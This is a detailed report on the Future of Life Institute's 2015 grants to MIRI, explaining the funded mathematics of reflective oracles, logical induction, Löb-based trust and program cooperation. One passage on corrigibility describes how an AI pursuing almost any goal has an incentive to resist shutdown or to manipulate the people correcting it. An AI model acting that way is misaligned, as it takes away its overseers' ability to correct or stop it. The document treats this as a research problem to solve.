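# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

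## The 2015 competition and what MIRI was awarded

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In 2015 it ran a grant competition for research on the safety of artificial intelligence. The money came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. The 37 winning projects included "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests", from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where Benja (also spelled Benya) Fallenstein was a research fellow. FLI recommended $250,000 for the project.

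Alignment here means the problem of making powerful AI systems behave in ways that reliably fit human interests. MIRI later called its approach to this problem agent foundations. Revathi Kumar's profile of the project for FLI, *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (2016), describes the approach as developing the basic concepts and theories most likely to help people engineer beneficial systems later. In practice, MIRI used mathematics to study how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, before anyone knew what an advanced AI system would look like.

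### From Puerto Rico to 37 awards

The competition grew out of a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where 79 people spent three days discussing the future of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and FLI, paid for the whole event, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report*. The meeting led to an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, and to a longer document of research priorities. Musk took part, and on 15 January CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that counted him among its advisers, announced that he had provided $10 million for a grants programme run by FLI.

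FLI issued its call for proposals a week later. It planned to give out about $6 million in this first round, for projects of up to three years. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required research to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable, and gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. FLI also wanted projects that ordinary science funders would pass over as too long-term, speculative or far from the mainstream. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) said that applicants did not need conventional academic credentials. These terms suited MIRI, which worked outside the universities on problems about AI systems that did not yet exist.

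The review had two rounds. Applicants for project grants submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV by 1 March. FLI received about 300 applications requesting a total of roughly $100 million, and expert reviewers invited about the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, according to FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark (Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*). These were due on 17 May, with a limit of 15 pages for project grants. Outside experts assessed them confidentially, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them and adjust budgets. Reviewers were to judge proposals by expected good per dollar, considering scientific merit, originality, the team's qualifications and cost. They could support a project that was unlikely to succeed if success would matter enough.

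FLI kept the reviews confidential, so the panel's opinion of the Fallenstein proposal is not public, but the size of the award suggests it was favorable. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and Fallenstein's received two and a half times that amount. Only three of the 32 project grants were larger.

Open Philanthropy became involved partway through the competition, when its staff read first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded. Around May, they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. After sitting in on the June panel, Open Philanthropy decided to give $1,186,000, which it judged enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest. Dario Amodei, one of its scientific advisers, was a reviewer on the panel. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects were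 below the funding line when it decided to contribute. It did not name them, so it is unclear from the published record whether the Fallenstein award depended on its money.

There were also personal ties between this second funder and MIRI. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that two of the proposals were submitted on MIRI's behalf, that MIRI's former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, now worked for GiveWell, and that his successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy praised the panel's decisions, but given these ties, its praise is weak evidence about MIRI in particular. The main risk it saw was that the research might not contribute anything useful to AI safety, a risk it thought applied to the whole field at that stage.

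On 1 July FLI announced 37 teams that would share about $7 million. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) wrote only that the teams "have been recommended for funding"; payment was planned over three years. FLI's annual report put the total at $7.1 million, but the individual awards it lists add up to about $6.7 million, and FLI's current page for the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The Fallenstein award was a little under 4 per cent of the itemised total. By far the largest award, $1.5 million, went to an Oxford-based research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

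### How Musk's money arrived

FLI's accounts do not show a $10 million gift in 2015. According to the tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, FLI's total revenue was $2.1 million that year, $3.3 million in 2016 and $2.3 million in 2017. The terms of the gift partly explain this. Musk had spoken of "committing" the money, and a week after the announcement Galef (2015) called it a pledge in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* on FLI's website. Open Philanthropy, which worked closely with FLI on the competition, reported that Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million and that FLI had to spend $2 million a year for three years.

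FLI planned to make the grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The host charity legally owns the money in such a fund, and the adviser, here FLI, recommends where it should go. A payment from Musk into the fund would therefore not count as FLI revenue.

Comparing FLI's annual reports with its tax filings suggests that the fund accounts for only some of the difference. FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, but its tax filing shows expenses of only $1.7 million, so about $1.2 million of what it counted as its own spending must have been paid outside its accounts. The figures for the next two years nearly match. The *2016 Annual Report* (2017) gives spending of $2.6 million, 84 per cent of it for AI research, and the filing gives $2.7 million. For 2017, both figures are close to $2 million. By then the grants seem to have passed through FLI's own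 accounts, at about the pace that Musk's terms allowed.

Musk's money most likely became available to FLI in yearly portions. The published figures don't show whether he had paid the full sum into the donor-advised fund at the start. His family foundation is an unlikely source for the first portion. Quartz reviewed the foundation's tax records and found that it gave less than $500,000 a year on average up to 2015 and had assets of just $57,000 that year.

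FLI set aside the remaining $4 million of the pledge for later work. It opened a second competition in December 2017, this time on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks), and awarded $2 million in 2018, according to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

FLI issued a "multi-year grant" as a series of one-year grants, each of which depended on a progress report. A committee could renew the grant at the same level, cut it, raise it or end it. Some grantees complained that this made hiring and planning harder. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists the multi-year awards as running from 1 September 2015 to 31 August 2018, and its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) describes most of that year's payments as second instalments. The $250,000 was thus the maximum FLI expected to pay if all went well, and the amounts MIRI received each year have to be checked separately.

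### The awards that involved MIRI

MIRI took part in four of the 37 projects. Two were its own, and MIRI announced in *Grants and fundraisers* that it had won a total of $299,310 for them.

| Lead researcher | Project | Sum recommended | MIRI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests | $250,000 | Its own research programme, over three years |
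| Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts | $49,310 | A project based at MIRI |
| Ramana Kumar, University of Cambridge | Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning | $36,750 | Fallenstein collaborated; MIRI administered the award |
| Owain Evans, University of Oxford | Inferring Human Values: Learning "Ought", not "Is" | $227,212 | Jessica Taylor collaborated |

MIRI said it would spend the $250,000 on workshops and "a few person-years of research". Spread evenly over three years, the award came to about $83,000 a year, enough for roughly one researcher and little else. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of the three-year projects averaged only about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

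AI Impacts studies when advanced AI might arrive and what its effects might be. Its proposal included estimating the computing power of the human brain and collecting historical cases of sudden technological progress. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the award would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

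Ramana Kumar's project concerned agents that rewrite their own code. Such an agent should do this only if it can trust the agent that results, but trying to prove that it can leads to paradoxes of self-reference. Kumar proposed to take partial solutions that existed as pen-and-paper proofs and build them into HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. This report covers the results with MIRI's other work on proof and trust.

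The Evans project was closer to machine learning and psychology. Economists and AI researchers already had algorithms that infer what people want from what they choose, but these usually assume that people choose optimally. Such an algorithm would infer that someone who means to save money but keeps spending it wants to spend. Evans proposed methods that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and limited planning, and intended to test them by comparing their inferences with people's own accounts of their preferences. By the end of 2016 FLI had listed two papers under this award, on learning the preferences of agents who are ignorant, inconsistent or limited in their reasoning. Evans wrote both with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman. Taylor, who joined MIRI as a research fellow after the awards were announced, is not an author of either, and FLI listed Taylor's papers from that period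 under the Fallenstein award. FLI's rule was to pay the lead researcher's institution, so the $227,212 should not be counted as MIRI's income.

### What Fallenstein proposed

The public summary of the Fallenstein project opens with a comparison to early rocketry. In 1903, according to the summary, the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wrote down a simple model of a multistage rocket and derived the equation that governs a rocket under ideal conditions. In modern notation the equation is

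Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after burning fuel. The equation leaves out air and gravity. Even so, it shows that each further gain in speed costs disproportionately more fuel, which is why dropping empty stages helps, and engineers could learn this decades before anyone reached space. Fallenstein's team hoped to do the same for AI with toy models (deliberately simplified cases that isolate one difficulty) and with formal foundations.

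The analogy makes the strategy easy to grasp, but it favours MIRI's case because Tsiolkovsky could rely on Newton's mechanics, which already described real rockets. In 2015 there was no comparable theory of advanced AI to simplify, and a toy model might leave out what mattered. Revathi Kumar acknowledges in the profile that everything about such systems was hypothetical and that early work might prove irrelevant. The team answered that failing to prepare could be worse. It also did not expect to solve every part of the problem beforehand, since people might hand some of the work to early smarter-than-human systems, provided they could trust the results.

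The technical abstract lists three main aims. The first was to improve toy models of corrigible agents, meaning agents with no incentive to resist or manipulate people who try to correct them or shut them down. This is difficult because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and keeps that goal. A machine told to cure cancer has a reason to avoid being turned off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The team wanted a design in which that reason never arises, because locking the machine down more tightly would leave it in place.

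The second aim was to continue building formal foundations for embedded agents. Standard models in AI treat the agent and its environment as separate systems that exchange only actions and observations. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it reasons about, so other parts of that world can damage or change it. It may also have to predict its own future behaviour, and it is always smaller than the world it is trying to model. The usual definitions of rational behaviour do not cover such an agent.

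Third, the team wanted to overcome obstacles to flexible cooperation between agents. If two agents each decide by predicting the other, each prediction depends on the other, and a theory of rational choice has to specify where this circular reasoning stops.

The abstract also mentions first steps on several problems that nobody had yet put into mathematical form, such as ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of things assumed to exist in a description of the world. Suppose programmers give a system the goal of making diamonds, defined as an arrangement of carbon atoms, and the system then learns a more accurate physics in which atoms are not basic objects. The goal still refers to something, but somebody has to work out how to identify it in the new model.

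The team made modest promises to "improve" models, "continue" preliminary efforts and "take initial steps". FLI had asked applicants to state what they would produce and when, but the published abstract contains no such schedule, so outsiders can measure the work only against these broad aims.

MIRI had already used the project's title for its technical agenda, which set out the open problems it wanted researchers to work on. It later renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". MIRI said in its announcement that the award would fund work on those problems. FLI was therefore funding part of a programme already in progress, which makes it hard to credit any single theorem to the grant. Open Philanthropy raised the same difficulty about the competition in general. It thought that eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective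 altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar, who would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without the money. It did not name them, but MIRI fits the description.

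## Reflective oracles and logical induction

FLI published its profile of the Fallenstein project on 30 September 2016, thirteen months into the three-year award. In it, Kumar lists six papers as the project's output. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, is about players in a game who have to predict one another. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* were steps towards logical induction. Of the last two papers, one is about cooperation between programs and the other is about "quantilizers", a design for AI systems that optimise less aggressively.

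| Paper | Authors | Appeared | MIRI's date for the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents | Andrew Critch | February 2016 | 2015 |
| Quantilizers | Jessica Taylor | 2016 | 2015 |
| Inductive Coherence | Scott Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Abram Demski, Nate Soares | April 2016 | Late 2015 to early 2016 |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor | April 2016 | Late 2015 to early 2016 |
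| A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem | Jan Leike, Taylor, Fallenstein | 2016 | 2015 |
| Logical Induction | Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares, Taylor | September 2016 | 2016 |

All six papers appeared after the award period began in September 2015, but some of the research may be older. In its review of 2015, MIRI (2016) classed every paper except *Logical Induction* as that year's research. It did not say how much of the work on three of those five was done before September.

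There is strong evidence that *Logical Induction* resulted from the award. Garrabrant and colleagues did the work in 2016 and acknowledge support from FLI's grants programme, with a grant number. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein thank two colleagues for comments but name no funder, and Leike was at the Australian National University, not MIRI. The main evidence linking their paper to the award is therefore FLI's list.

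Even *Logical Induction*, which FLI helped to pay for, had other support, and MIRI might well have produced it anyway. Eight people wrote the six papers, and the award could pay for far fewer. MIRI hired Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant between August and December 2015, and it attributed its faster growth to a successful summer fundraiser. After the fundraiser it also began paying its outside research associates, and Garrabrant was one of them before joining full-time.

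The list covers only the first year or so. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented the same theory again in the award's second year.

### Reflective oracles

The grain of truth paper depends on reflective oracles, an idea that MIRI had before the award. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) set out the idea in August 2015, after FLI had announced the winners but before the award period began. The three credit MIRI for its support, and MIRI says the work began before 2015.

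The work on reflective oracles begins with a game called Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic computer programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If both could predict correctly, no outcome would be stable, because the player who foresaw a loss would switch. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, each run starts another run inside it, and neither program ever finishes.

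Game theory avoids this by letting players choose at random. In Matching Pennies, each player should choose heads half the time. But game theory also treats the players as separate from the rest of the world, while for an embedded agent, other agents are part of the environment. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory in which an agent could reason about other agents in the same way as about anything else.

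They used an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. A reflective oracle O takes a program M and a fraction p, and answers 1 or 0 to the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult O. For programs that are sure to finish and output 0 or 1, the definition is:

- if P(M outputs 1) > p, O answers 1 with certainty;
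- if P(M outputs 1) < p, O answers 0 with certainty;
- if P(M outputs 1) = p, O may answer at random, with any probability.

The last clause prevents a paradox. Take a program M that queries the oracle about its own output at p = 1/2 and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, making q equal to 1. If q were above 1/2, M would output 1 less than half the time, so q would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictions. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 with probability 1/2, which is consistent because M then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may randomise.

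An oracle has to be consistent about every program at once, and Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point argument to prove that such an oracle exists. They describe a candidate oracle with two infinite tables. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. Each table constrains the other. A program's entry depends on its next step. If that step is a coin flip, the entry is the average of the entries for the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's odds. If it is a call to the oracle, the weights come from the answer table. The answer table must in turn obey the three rules above.

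A pair of tables that meets all these constraints is a fixed point, because applying the rules to it can give back the same pair. An extension of a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that such a pair exists, provided the rules leave no gaps in the permitted answers. Allowing the oracle to randomise prevents these gaps. Otherwise, its answer would jump from 0 to 1 as a program's probability passed p, skipping the 1/2 that the self-contradicting program requires. The proof is non-constructive, meaning it shows that an oracle exists without giving a way to find one.

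An agent can use such an oracle to make decisions. Suppose it must choose between actions 0 and 1, whose expected utilities u₀ and u₁ lie between 0 and 1. It considers a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle about E at p = 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns. If u₀ is 0.8 and u₁ is 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle returns 0. The agent doesn't have to simulate its environment, so it avoids the infinite loop even when the environment contains other agents that decide in the same way.

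Fallenstein and colleagues proved that if several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's coin flips supply the randomness that the equilibrium requires. This result makes the players of game theory part of the world they reason about, as the project's second aim required. It does not explain how players settle on one equilibrium when a game has several. Each equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it, and all the agents consult the same oracle, so the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium they reach before they play.

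### The grain of truth problem

Real players usually have to learn how their opponents behave. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game can learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium. Each player starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the strategies the others might be using. The players update these probabilities as they watch the game, and each plays the best response to its current beliefs. The theorem requires every prior to give positive probability to the strategies the opponents are actually using, a condition known as a grain of truth.

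This is hard to arrange because the opponents are working out best responses too. The players need a class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their class contains the strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects one of these strategies does best with another from the same class. If "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class no longer contains all the best responses. Before 2016 researchers had found only small classes that contain their own best responses.

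Leike and colleagues found a very large class of this kind. It contains every strategy that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can compute, including every ordinary computable strategy. Such a program can also compute a weighted average of all the strategies in the class, so the average belongs to the class. The best response to that average also belongs to it, by the decision method described above. A Bayesian player can therefore assign some probability to facing other Bayesian players as powerful as itself.

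If the players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough. Suppose that in Matching Pennies the first player repeats heads, heads, tails while the second always plays heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds and could win all of them by doing the opposite of the first. But its prior may give a high probability to a world in which playing tails even once means no reward ever again, so it never plays tails and never finds out that it was wrong.

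Leike and colleagues dealt with this by using Thompson sampling, a method that adds exploration. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all players do this, then for any computable game and any margin ε > 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best possible response tends to 1. The players thus approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. However, they learn only about situations that arise, so they might respond badly to a move that nobody has made. The theorem sets no limit on how long the process takes. Its proof is in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

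No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed how to approximate one. Their procedure gives rounded answers to the first k questions and runs the relevant programs for k steps to check for contradictions. It then adds another question and more precision, and backtracks if it reaches a dead end. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have. Quantities that can be approximated in this way are called limit-computable. Kumar's statement that the result can be "readily computably approximated" is too generous, because a user would not know how far off the approximation was.

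Kumar also wrote that the result shows that ordinary expected-utility maximisation is enough for optimal play in games. This is wrong for unknown games. In the example above, a player that maximises expected utility gets stuck, and Thompson sampling departs from that rule by acting on one hypothesis at a time. The claim was closer to the truth for known games, but the proof was incomplete. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Leike and Taylor are among the 2025 paper's four authors, so it partly corrects their own work.

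Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof that, in a known, computable, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole oracle class eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The paper also extends reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs and describes an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

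It also explains how the solution avoids earlier impossibility theorems. The economist John Nachbar had shown that no class of strategies can satisfy several reasonable-looking conditions at once. One condition requires every randomised strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the randomised strategy takes with at least some minimum probability. The oracle class violates this condition because some of its randomised strategies have no such counterpart. FLI did not fund the work, which appeared seven years after the award period ended, and none of its four authors lists MIRI as an affiliation. It is still evidence that the ideas lasted.

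### Logical induction

The agents in these results have unlimited time to think. Logical induction is a theory of reasoners with limited time, who are therefore uncertain about facts that follow from what they already know. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian who is certain of the usual axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every statement provable from them, including the value of any digit of pi.

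MIRI first split the problem in two. *Inductive Coherence* dealt with logical relationships, such as the rule that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims should add up to at most 1, even before anyone can check either claim. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* dealt with learning statistical patterns when answers may arrive only after very long delays. MIRI initially thought the two approaches were incompatible, but Garrabrant then found a single criterion that covered both. MIRI (2017) called this possibly its most significant technical result to date.

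The criterion treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day n means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75 per cent that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction outputs more and more theorems. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares based on past and present prices, and it is efficient if its daily computation grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

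A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader who bought one share a day would risk a limited sum until the proof appeared, and make 50 cents a day from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor as a market that no efficient trader can exploit, and prove that a computable one exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm combines the trades of more and more traders, and each day sets prices at which the combination has almost nothing to gain.

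Nobody has the computing power to work out the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, for example. If no efficient method predicts distant digits better than chance, a sensible probability that a given one is a 7 is 10 per cent. A logical inductor's prices for such claims approach 10 cents as it considers later and later digits. If they repeatedly fell to 8 cents, a trader could buy at that price each time. Ten shares would cost 80 cents, and on average one of them would pay $1. By limiting the number of unsettled bets, the trader could repeat this forever at bounded risk, which the criterion forbids.

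Traders must adjust their orders continuously as prices change, for much the same reason that a reflective oracle must be able to randomise. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance the market. A trader that adjusts its orders continuously can only switch from buying to selling by passing through a price at which it does neither. For a series of such sentences, the prices converge on 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether they will be above or below it.

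### What the guarantees cover

Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of properties from this one criterion. In the limit, the prices converge and obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0. Those limits for theorems and contradictions are easy to achieve, since a program could start every sentence at 0 and raise it to 1 once someone proves it. The more impressive results concern timing. Suppose an efficient program generates a series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, which take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and ever longer to prove. The price of φₙ on day n still tends to 1, because the inductor learns the pattern and assigns high prices before the proofs are found.

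A sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove keeps a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A logical inductor also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current prices, and on average its present prices match what it expects its later prices to be. The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, it says that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where the symbol ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes over time". If a logical inductor supposes that it will later consider φ more than 95 per cent likely, its probability for φ on that supposition is already at least about 95 per cent. The exact theorem blurs the condition slightly, to allow for paradoxical sentences. If φ says that its own later price will be below one half, then learning that this price will be one half or more is proof that φ is false, and the inductor should not defer to its later belief.

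This matters for AI systems that must rely on conclusions they will reach later, or on successors that reason in the same way. But it covers only the accuracy of beliefs, so a system could trust its future reasoning completely and still have harmful goals.

The algorithm is computable, meaning that a program can work out each day's prices in a finite time. But it has to search by brute force through every efficient trading strategy, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as abysmal. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and no program can calculate how long that is. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so they could be nonsense for a billion years. The result about pi therefore guarantees nothing about any particular digit on any particular day. A user also cannot direct the algorithm towards a chosen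 conjecture.

Garrabrant and colleagues accepted that the algorithm was impractical. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out. The theory's basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. They suggested trying something similar with a small set of fast traders in a limited area of reasoning, but did not test this.

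Logical induction also leaves a gap in the theory of how agents make decisions. An agent choosing between actions has to consider what would happen if it took each one. If the agent is a deterministic program, all but one of those actions are logically impossible, so it has to consider what would follow from a false mathematical statement. A logical inductor may give reasonable answers while the statement is still unsettled, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not prove that it does. Once deduction refutes the statement, the probability the inductor assigns to it falls towards zero, and the theory does not guarantee sensible answers about what would follow from it.

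## Proof-based trust, cooperation and corrigibility

Logical induction gives a reasoner reason to trust its later beliefs, but only approximately and in the long run. MIRI's older work on trust aimed at certainty. An AI system would rewrite its own code, or build a successor, only after proving that the result was safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this plan.

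### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for proving statements, that is at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. Write □P for "T proves P". According to Löb's theorem,

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

A consistent system T cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. It can prove "if P is provable in T, then P" only for statements P that it already proves. For example, if T could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

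*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) explains why this matters for self-improving AI. Suppose an agent wants to build a more capable successor that acts only when it has proved an action safe. The agent can't check those actions in advance, because the successor will think of actions that the agent has not. It has to argue in general that any action the successor has proved safe is safe. If both use T, this step is □P → P, which T cannot prove for every P. MIRI calls the wider problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

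A stronger system can trust a weaker one, so T₁₀₀ can trust T₉₉, which can trust T₉₈, and so on. But each generation loses some reasoning power, and the chain eventually ends. The same obstacle arises when an agent reasons about itself, as the online essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues. An agent that acts on its own proofs already relies on something it can't prove, so the demand for proof may be too strict.

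In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) showed how to continue the chain without weakening it. They defined a copy of HOL's logic inside the proof checker HOL and showed that if the inner copy proves a statement of a suitable kind, the statement is true in the outer system. Löb's theorem rules this out unless the outer system assumes something extra. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size so large that its existence guarantees a model of set theory. The inner copy can't use the same assumption, so each further round of trust requires another such cardinal.

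Fallenstein had proposed a way round this countdown in 2012, called model polymorphism, which leaves the number of cardinals as a variable. The 2015 paper illustrates it with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the current system demands a proof that, for every t,

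if there are t nested large cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

Installing v uses up one update, so to show that the current system is safe for t + 1 updates, it is enough to show that v is safe for t. The reflection principle permits this step but requires one more cardinal. The extra cardinal and the used update cancel out, so v can set exactly the same condition for its own successor.

MIRI described the result as an infinite chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, provided that none can delegate a task forever. Without that condition, every system could put off a task because it had proved that the next one would do it, and the task would never get done.

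HOL checked the proofs mechanically, so errors in the reasoning are very unlikely. The guarantee still depends on the existence of infinitely many large cardinals, which Fallenstein and Kumar derive from a stronger assumption that set theorists often use. It also depends on someone defining "safe". The paper supplied a principle for verifying self-replacing systems but no working system that used it.

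### What Kumar's award paid for

Fallenstein and Kumar presented the paper in Nanjing in late August 2015, eight weeks after FLI announced its awards. The main work must have come before the announcement, and their acknowledgements don't mention FLI. The public code, *hol-reflection*, does credit an FLI grant, which fits MIRI's statement in *New paper* (2015) that the award would let the two continue their collaboration. Their next goal was to build toy agents inside HOL that reason by model polymorphism.

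The agents were to operate in Botworld, a grid world whose robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. Each agent had a "suggester", which could be complicated and untrustworthy, and a simple "verifier". The suggester would propose an action along with a proof that the action was no worse than a default. The verifier would check the proof and carry out either the suggestion or the default. The task was to construct an agent that could turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same design.

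By January 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had defined Botworld in HOL, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness, but the library for model polymorphism was unfinished. One difficulty was the size of the suggester's proofs, which had to contain a copy of Botworld, the agent's goals and the machinery of model polymorphism. The time HOL needed grew faster than the number of definitions. The underlying tools had already taken more than 25 person-years, and the talk's estimate for this work was another four, which an award of $36,750 could not have covered.

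The project did not reach its original goal. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) lists workshops under the award but no publications. Ramana Kumar, by then at DeepMind, told Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, that the proof was a massive undertaking. He said the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype would take. That is a useful result for a small award meant partly to find out how hard the job was. He also suggested that logical inductors might solve the problem another way.

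Some later work on self-improvement no longer requires proof. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that uses large AI models to propose changes to its own code and searches for those that improve its measured performance. Such a system is far easier to build, but testing covers only the cases tried, while the Botworld proof was meant to cover every later version.

### Cooperation between programs

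Löb's theorem stands in the way of trust, but it can help programs cooperate, which was the third aim of the Fallenstein award. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, demonstrated this with a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | You get 0, other gets 3 |
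| You defect | You get 3, other gets 0 | 1 each |

Defecting gains a point whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect. Cooperation becomes possible if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither side gains by substituting a different program. But adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code is enough to stop them from cooperating.

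Critch's example, FairBot, is less fragile. It searches for a proof, up to k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and it cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them gave the right answer with a valid argument. In fact, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot, with limit k, cooperates with its copy. If a proof of p(k) exists within the limit, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. Anyone can prove this from the code, for every k:

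□ₖ p(k) → p(k),

where □ₖ means "provable in at most k characters". This is the premise of Löb's theorem with a limit on length. Critch proved that a version of the theorem survives the limit: p(k) is then provable for every k above some threshold. The limit does no harm because a single general proof covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k down. The proof soon fits within the limit, and both programs find it.

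FairBot also cannot be exploited. As long as the proof system proves only truths, there is no proof that a defecting opponent will cooperate, so FairBot defects too and never gets 0 points. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting.

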